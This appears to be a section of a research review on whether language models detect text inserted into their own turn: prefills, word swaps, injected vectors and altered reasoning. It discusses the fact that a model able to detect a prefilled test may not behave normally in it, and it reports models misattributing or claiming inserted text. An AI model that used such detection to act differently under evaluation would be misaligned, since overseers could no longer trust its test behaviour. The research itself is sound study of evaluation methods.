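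All four models could do the sum when asked. But a probe on Qwen-2.5-1.5B could read the correct result only in the higher layers, after the middle layers had compared the digits, so the result came too late to affect the verdict. When the researchers added the hidden state from layer 22 back into layer 1 at the next digit, the model could use the result in its check, and its accuracy on repeated errors improved by around 81%.

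In the Eiffel Tower example, a comparison of digits would approve "1899" because the misprinted passage contains the same date. The model would be using a real signal, but one that tracks agreement with the passage rather than truth. Gemma's verdicts on trivia must rest on something broader, because the question contains no answer to match. They draw on what the model has stored, or at least on how plausible an answer looks given what it has stored. Approval falls steadily from Gemma's own errors to plausible errors, then clearly wrong answers, then unrelated ones, which fits a plausibility check well. Such a check can be second-order, in that it happens after the model chooses an answer and can disagree with that choice, and still have most of the same blind spots.

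The arithmetic result suggests one reason why. If Gemma's evaluation forms around layers 21 to 30, facts that it retrieves only in later layers would come too late to affect it. Adding Gemma's late-layer states to earlier layers, as Bertolazzi and colleagues did with sums, would test whether Gemma has the knowledge to reject some of the 68% of errors it approves.

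## Altered outputs: whether models register text they did not choose

The experiments on Gemma changed the model's hidden states but not the wording of its answer. Researchers can instead insert words the model did not generate into its turn, let it continue, and look for a reaction in its next-token probabilities, hidden states or reports.

Such a reaction depends on whether the text matches what the model predicted or planned to write. In the Eiffel Tower example, the last column of the table shows this property, which is separate from both truth and agreement with the passage. The property matters in its own right because developers often test a model by writing part of its reply and observing how it continues. If the model can detect that it did not write that part, the test may not show how it would normally behave.

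### Uncertainty on the model's own text

Two quantities describe how well a text fits a model's predictions. The surprisal of a token is the negative of its log-probability, and entropy is the average surprisal to expect if the model draws the next token from its own distribution:

$$S_t(v) = -\ln p_t(v), \qquad H_t = \sum_v p_t(v)\, S_t(v).$$

Here $p_t(v)$ is the probability the model gives to token $v$ at position $t$. A choice between two equally likely tokens has an entropy of 0.69 nats. If their probabilities are instead 0.99 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.056 nats.

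Asvin G. and Lindsey report that chat models have three to four times lower entropy on their own text than on other text. The size of the gap depends heavily on what the other text is. Llama-3.1-70B had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat answers and 1.74 on ordinary web pages, but web pages also differ from chat answers in subject, style and format. Other models' answers to the same prompts are a fairer comparison, and against those the gap was 0.1 to 0.4 nats for models of about 70 billion parameters and essentially absent at about 2 billion.

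Base models show little of this effect. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B had nearly the same entropy on the chat version's answers as on answers by other models. The chat version had written those answers, so this didn't quite test the base model on its own text. A second experiment followed OLMo-3 32B through training and tested each checkpoint on text that the same checkpoint had written. The base model again showed no advantage for its own text. After fine-tuning on example replies, an advantage appeared, but only for text in the Assistant's turn. Training on preferences between replies extended the advantage to text in the user's turn and text without any chat format, and reinforcement learning widened it. Neither fine-tuning nor preference training trains the model on replies as it generates them, so the effect can arise without that kind of training.

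A possible mechanism is that a model's own text contains few unexpected tokens, and that this keeps its later predictions confident. To test it, Asvin G. and Lindsey fixed a context, appended a single token of their choice, and compared the entropy before ($H$) with the entropy after ($H'$). The result was roughly a straight line:

$$\frac{H' - H}{H} \approx a\,\frac{S - H}{H} + \beta.$$

The slope $a$ was similar for the chat model on chat prompts, the chat model on web text and the base model on web text. In all three cases, the further a token's surprisal rose above the expected level, the higher the entropy of the next prediction. The intercept $\beta$ was near zero on web text but strongly negative on chat prompts, where entropy fell even after a token exactly as surprising as expected. Some of that difference may be due to position, because the chat measurements were all taken at the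 start of a reply, where one token can determine much of what follows.

When Asvin G. and Lindsey steered Llama's hidden states towards different levels of surprise, the entropy of its output changed by about as much as the target level did. Steering along the uncertainty signal had 1% to 4% of the effect expected from a signal that controls the output. So the surprise signal passes the fourth test, though what it controls is how sharply the model predicts the next token.

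Starting a reply on a topic the model was unlikely to choose has a similar effect. When asked to "think of a food", a chat model mostly names the same few foods, while a base model names a wide range. The researchers placed the opening "Haggis is" after that request and also after a request to describe haggis. In all eight subject areas they tried, the chat model's entropy over the rest of the reply was higher when the request had not named the topic. The base model's entropy was lower in that case, perhaps because the opening narrowed a question that the request had left open.

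### Swapping a word as the model writes

*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, August 2026) alters the model's text throughout the answer. Whenever a model writes "the", the program replaces it with an unrelated word, such as "canoe", and the model continues from the altered text. Nobody tells the model about this or asks whether it noticed. Cetoli tested 19 open-weight models with about 2 to 72 billion parameters on 100 easy factual questions. The replacements for each question were 100 household words and the phrase "Mandela effect", a name for shared false memories.

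In all 19 models, surprisal over the eight tokens after a swap was 0.06 to 0.54 nats higher than in an unaltered answer. Three language models then judged the replies by majority vote. The table shows six of the 19 models, and a reply can count in several columns.

| Model | Rise in surprisal (nats) | Flags the odd word | Becomes incoherent or fixated | Still gives the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
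| gpt-oss-20B | 0.54 | 13% | 97% | 12% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.40 | 3% | 82% | 28% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.38 | 14% | 82% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.18 | 46% | 76% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.14 | 13% | 74% | 42% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 0.06 | 1% | 79% | 36% |

Across all the models, between 1% and 46% of replies remarked that a word was out of place, but fewer than 0.1% said that a word had been replaced, and the highest rate of saying so for any one model was 1.3%. Models that commented on the odd word usually gave an innocent explanation. Gemma 3 27B, whose "the" had been replaced with "scarf", said it had been trying to be playful, and Qwen2.5-14B blamed a typo in the user's question.

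Surprisal rises in every model, but the choice of baseline makes this weaker evidence than it seems. Cetoli compares the tokens right after each swap with the average over a separate, unaltered answer. The word after "the" is usually a noun, which may be harder to predict than the average token even without a swap. Suppose the unaltered answer averages 0.10 nats overall but 0.25 nats in the eight tokens after each "the". If those tokens average 0.30 nats after a swap, the benchmark records a rise of 0.20, though the swap added only 0.05. The two answers also diverge after the first swap, so later comparisons are between different sentences. Continuing the unaltered text for eight tokens from each swap point, which Cetoli notes would be more thorough, would remove both problems.

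A sentence with "canoe" in place of "the" is harder to continue, whoever wrote it, so even with a better baseline, a rise would not show that a model had detected interference. Placing the same altered sentences in the user's turn would show how much of the rise depends on their appearing in the model's own turn.

The low rate of replies that mention a replacement is also hard to interpret. A model given no sign of interference might well attribute the changed word to a typo. The program also kept swapping words in the model's comments, so one reply from Qwen2.5-32B stated that "Lantern is replaced with lantern".

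Still, the models whose surprisal rose most did not flag the out-of-place word most often. Qwen2.5-14B flagged it more than three times as often as gpt-oss-20B, although its surprisal rose only a third as much. Chat training may have made some models more likely to comment on their own text, but the pattern would also fit separate mechanisms for the rise in surprisal and the flagging.

### Disowning "bread"

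In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) investigated what a report of this kind depends on. A Claude model read a sentence, such as one about a crooked painting, and had to name the word that came to mind. Lindsey replaced the model's reply with a random word, such as "bread", and asked the model whether it had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. The models typically said it was an accident.

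A model could reach that judgment by rereading the conversation and inferring that "bread" was an unlikely reply. It could also use what it had computed before the reply, including its prediction of what to say. To test whether those earlier states matter, Lindsey repeated the experiment while adding a vector for "bread" to the hidden states at the tokens of the original sentence. Claude Opus 4.1 then often accepted "bread" as its intended reply and made up a reason why the word had come to mind.

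Lindsey measured how often the model called the word an accident over 50 random pairs of sentence and word. Several controls narrow the explanation:

| Change | What it tests | Result in Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Add the vector for the inserted word before the reply | Whether earlier states affect the verdict | Fewer replies call the word an accident |
| Add a vector for some other word | Whether any disturbance would do | Much less effect |
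| Add the matching vector after the reply | Whether the vector must come before the word | No similar effect |
| Ask the model to copy the sentence | Whether the vector has overwritten the text | Measured alongside, to rule this out |

Among the nine production Claude models, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 had the largest drops in the share of replies that called the word an accident, and many of the others had smaller drops. Each model's score is its best result over all the layers and strengths that Lindsey tried. With only 50 trials, choosing the best result tends to show some effect by chance, so the small drops are the least reliable.

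The result shows that the verdict depends on hidden states from before the inserted word, but not that those states contain an intention. The vector came from prompts that asked the model to talk about bread, so it may resemble a plan to say the word. It could also make bread seem relevant to the sentence, and the model might then judge "bread" a reasonable reply in retrospect. Lindsey allows for a range of possibilities between these two. The experiment also used very few prompts, injected vectors don't occur in ordinary use, and the Claude models differ in too many ways to tell why some did better. Lindsey describes these abilities as highly unreliable and suggests that the mechanism could be narrow, such as attention heads that compare the reply with the predicted one. The heads that compared digits in small models' arithmetic are a similar case.

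### Swapping the stored plan

Asvin G. and Lindsey went further, replacing everything Llama-3.1-70B had stored about the request. They told the model that researchers might have written the start of its reply, and asked it to answer a question and then say whether the researchers had done so.

At each position, attention stores vectors called keys and values, which later tokens use to draw on earlier ones. In one experiment, the model answered "think of a food" freely and correctly reported that its answer had not been prefilled. The researchers then reran it, replacing the keys and values at the user's message with those from "describe haggis". The model still produced the answer itself, but the answer no longer matched the stored request, and the model falsely reported that it had been prefilled. False reports like this occurred in all eight subject areas. Starting the replacement at the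 first token of the answer worked in five areas, and the other three needed a different starting point. Choosing among starting points gave the experiment more chances to succeed, so the result of eight out of eight overstates how reliable the effect is.

The opposite experiment began with a real prefill, such as "Haggis is" after "think of a food". In the five areas where the model reliably detected short prefills, it gave the verdict "prefilled" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99. Replacing the stored request with the one about haggis lowered this probability to below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth.

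Asvin G. and Lindsey interpret this as the model comparing its reply with a stored intention. A simpler explanation is that the model compares the reply with the prompt. The replaced vectors come from a message that names haggis, so when the model looks back, it may find a request about haggis followed by a reply about pizza. It could detect that mismatch without knowing what it had intended. Lindsey's experiment with "bread" is better protected against this explanation because it checked that the model could still read the original sentence.

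Either way, the model makes the comparison late. Replacing the stored request changed the verdict even when the replacement came after the answer was finished, just before the model began to analyse it. Gemma's confidence signal, by contrast, forms at the post-answer token, before anyone asks the model how confident it is.

This timing suggests that the verdict doesn't come from the surprise that affects entropy as the model writes. To test this, the researchers split the replacement's effect on the attention output into two parts, one along the directions they had found for surprise and entropy and one perpendicular to them. Adding only the first part left the verdict unchanged, while adding only the perpendicular part reproduced the full effect. The verdict therefore arises separately from the entropy effect, at least to the extent that those directions capture surprise. An inserted word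 could affect a model's probabilities even if the model answers that nothing was inserted.

### A bias that looks like detection

In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) demonstrate a further weakness of asking a model whether it noticed something. They added concept vectors to the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B and asked whether it had detected an injected thought. After they corrected for the model's usual preference for "no", its accuracy reached 97.3% for strong vectors at the earliest layer.

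They then added the same vectors and asked factual questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The vectors pushed the model towards "yes" by almost the same amount, so the apparent detection was a general shift towards "yes". In the strongest condition, the score for "yes" relative to "no" rose by 3.19 logits for the question about detection and by 3.22 for the factual questions. Over all 40 combinations of layer and strength, the average difference was −0.01.

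However, the model did better than chance on tasks that such a shift can't solve. When one of ten sentences had received a vector, the model picked the right one up to 88% of the time, against 10% by chance. It could also tell which of two sentences had received the stronger vector, with up to 83% accuracy against 50% by chance. It could do both only when the vectors were added in early layers. So the model had usable information about the disturbance that the yes-or-no question did not measure.

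These experiments altered hidden states rather than text, and the bias may not extend to other models or methods. *Latent Introspection* (2026) removed the vectors before asking the question. When the prompt explained how the model might identify the injection, it did so in 39.9% of cases, with 0.8% false alarms. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced detection to a circuit that suppresses the model's default "No" and is absent in the base model. Researchers separately dispute whether any of this amounts to introspection, and Singh and colleagues suspect that models merely respond to irregularity.

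A general bias towards "yes" would not explain the main results on altered text either. Lindsey compared the matching vector with vectors for other words, which should produce the same bias. The experiments on Llama-3.1-70B changed the verdict in both directions. Cetoli asked no question, which avoided the problem.

### Inserted replies and altered reasoning

Larger tests on recent models measure how often models are right when they report that text was altered. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), models first answered questions of taste, such as whether they preferred indie or blockbuster games. The researchers kept the questions on which a model always gave the same answer, then inserted text arguing for the other option. These questions have no correct answer, so a model can't be reacting to a factual error.

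When asked afterwards whether all the text was its own, Claude Opus 4.5 identified between 9% and 35% of the insertions, depending on whether they were in its reasoning, the start of its reply or an earlier turn. It never denied writing unaltered text. With more explicit prompting, it identified 95% of the insertions in its reasoning.

Models often resisted an insertion without detecting it, or detected it without resisting. In 25% of the trials with altered reasoning, Opus 4.5 moved back towards its usual preference and then claimed the inserted text as its own. When the insertion was at the start of the reply, it disowned the text but still went along with it in 28% of trials. Rewriting the inserted reasoning in another model's style made Claude models much more likely to disown it, but had little consistent effect on whether they resisted it. Resistance depended mainly on whether the text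 went against the model's preference, so it is poor evidence that a model has detected an insertion.

In transcripts of coding tasks, the testing software had accidentally left hidden formatting tags in messages by GPT-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cited the tags as a reason to think it had not written those messages. Removing the tags changed the results. Models rarely reported inserted text unless asked about it. When Wang and colleagues asked 14 models to continue altered conversations, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever volunteered that an earlier turn was not theirs.

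Safety training can lead models to give similar reports without recognizing whether they wrote the text. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) inserted harmful replies into conversations with ten open-weight models and asked Lindsey's question about them. The models said they had intended 25.3% of these replies. Their disavowals depended largely on the mechanism that produces refusals.

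Reasoning models are little better at detecting changes to their own reasoning. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, altered half of the reasoning traces of four large open-weight models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. When the models were warned that changes were possible, their accuracy was usually only modestly above the 50% expected by chance, including when the researchers had deleted the second half of the reasoning or replaced all of it with another model's. Without the warning, accuracy was at chance.

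The models were also no better at detecting changes to their own reasoning than changes to another model's. The differences on general-knowledge questions were not statistically significant for any model, and two of the four did slightly better on other models' reasoning. When told that someone had changed one step and asked to find it, they located an irrelevant inserted step 42.5% to 89.5% of the time, but a deleted or paraphrased step only a few percent of the time. Any careful reader can notice an irrelevant step. To detect a paraphrase, a model must retain some trace of its original wording or recognize that the new wording is not its own, and these models showed almost no sign of doing either.

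### Why surprise cannot stand in for truth

Suppose a model has read the passage with the misprinted date and gives the following probabilities to three answers. The figures are invented, but we should expect this order from a model that follows the passage.

| Answer | True? | Probability | Surprisal (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | No | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 1889 | Yes | 0.08 | 2.53 |
| 1925 | No | 0.001 | 6.91 |

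A detector that flags tokens above 2 nats of surprisal would miss the false "1899" and flag the true "1889". It would also flag "1925", but only because that date is unexpected. The same problem arises without a misprint in the prompt. A fluently worded misconception learned in training also has low surprisal, and under greedy decoding a model's own mistakes always consist of the most probable tokens available.

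Surprisal measures expectations formed from text. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) illustrates this with the capital of France. A model may assign "Paris" low surprisal because it has learned the fact, or only because "Paris" ends such sentences more often in its training data. Where writers are mostly right, the most frequent ending is usually the true one, so low surprisal is some evidence of truth.

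Surprise isn't a reliable sign of authorship either. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, Asvin G. (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B whether it had written various texts. The model almost never claimed famous passages, such as lines of Shakespeare, even though they had very low entropy because it had memorised them. It claimed its own one-sentence summaries with a probability of 0.85 to 0.88, but it was similarly confident that it had written summaries produced by a base model.

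This matters for experiments that insert errors to see whether a model will catch them, because an inserted "1 + 1 = 3" is both false and unexpected. Lindsey's random words and Cetoli's household objects are also limited, because they are unexpected but aren't false answers to anything. Separating the two properties would require inserting true answers that the model would not have given and false ones that it would have. In the example, a signal that tracks truth should react to "1899" and not to "1889", while one that tracks surprise should do the reverse.
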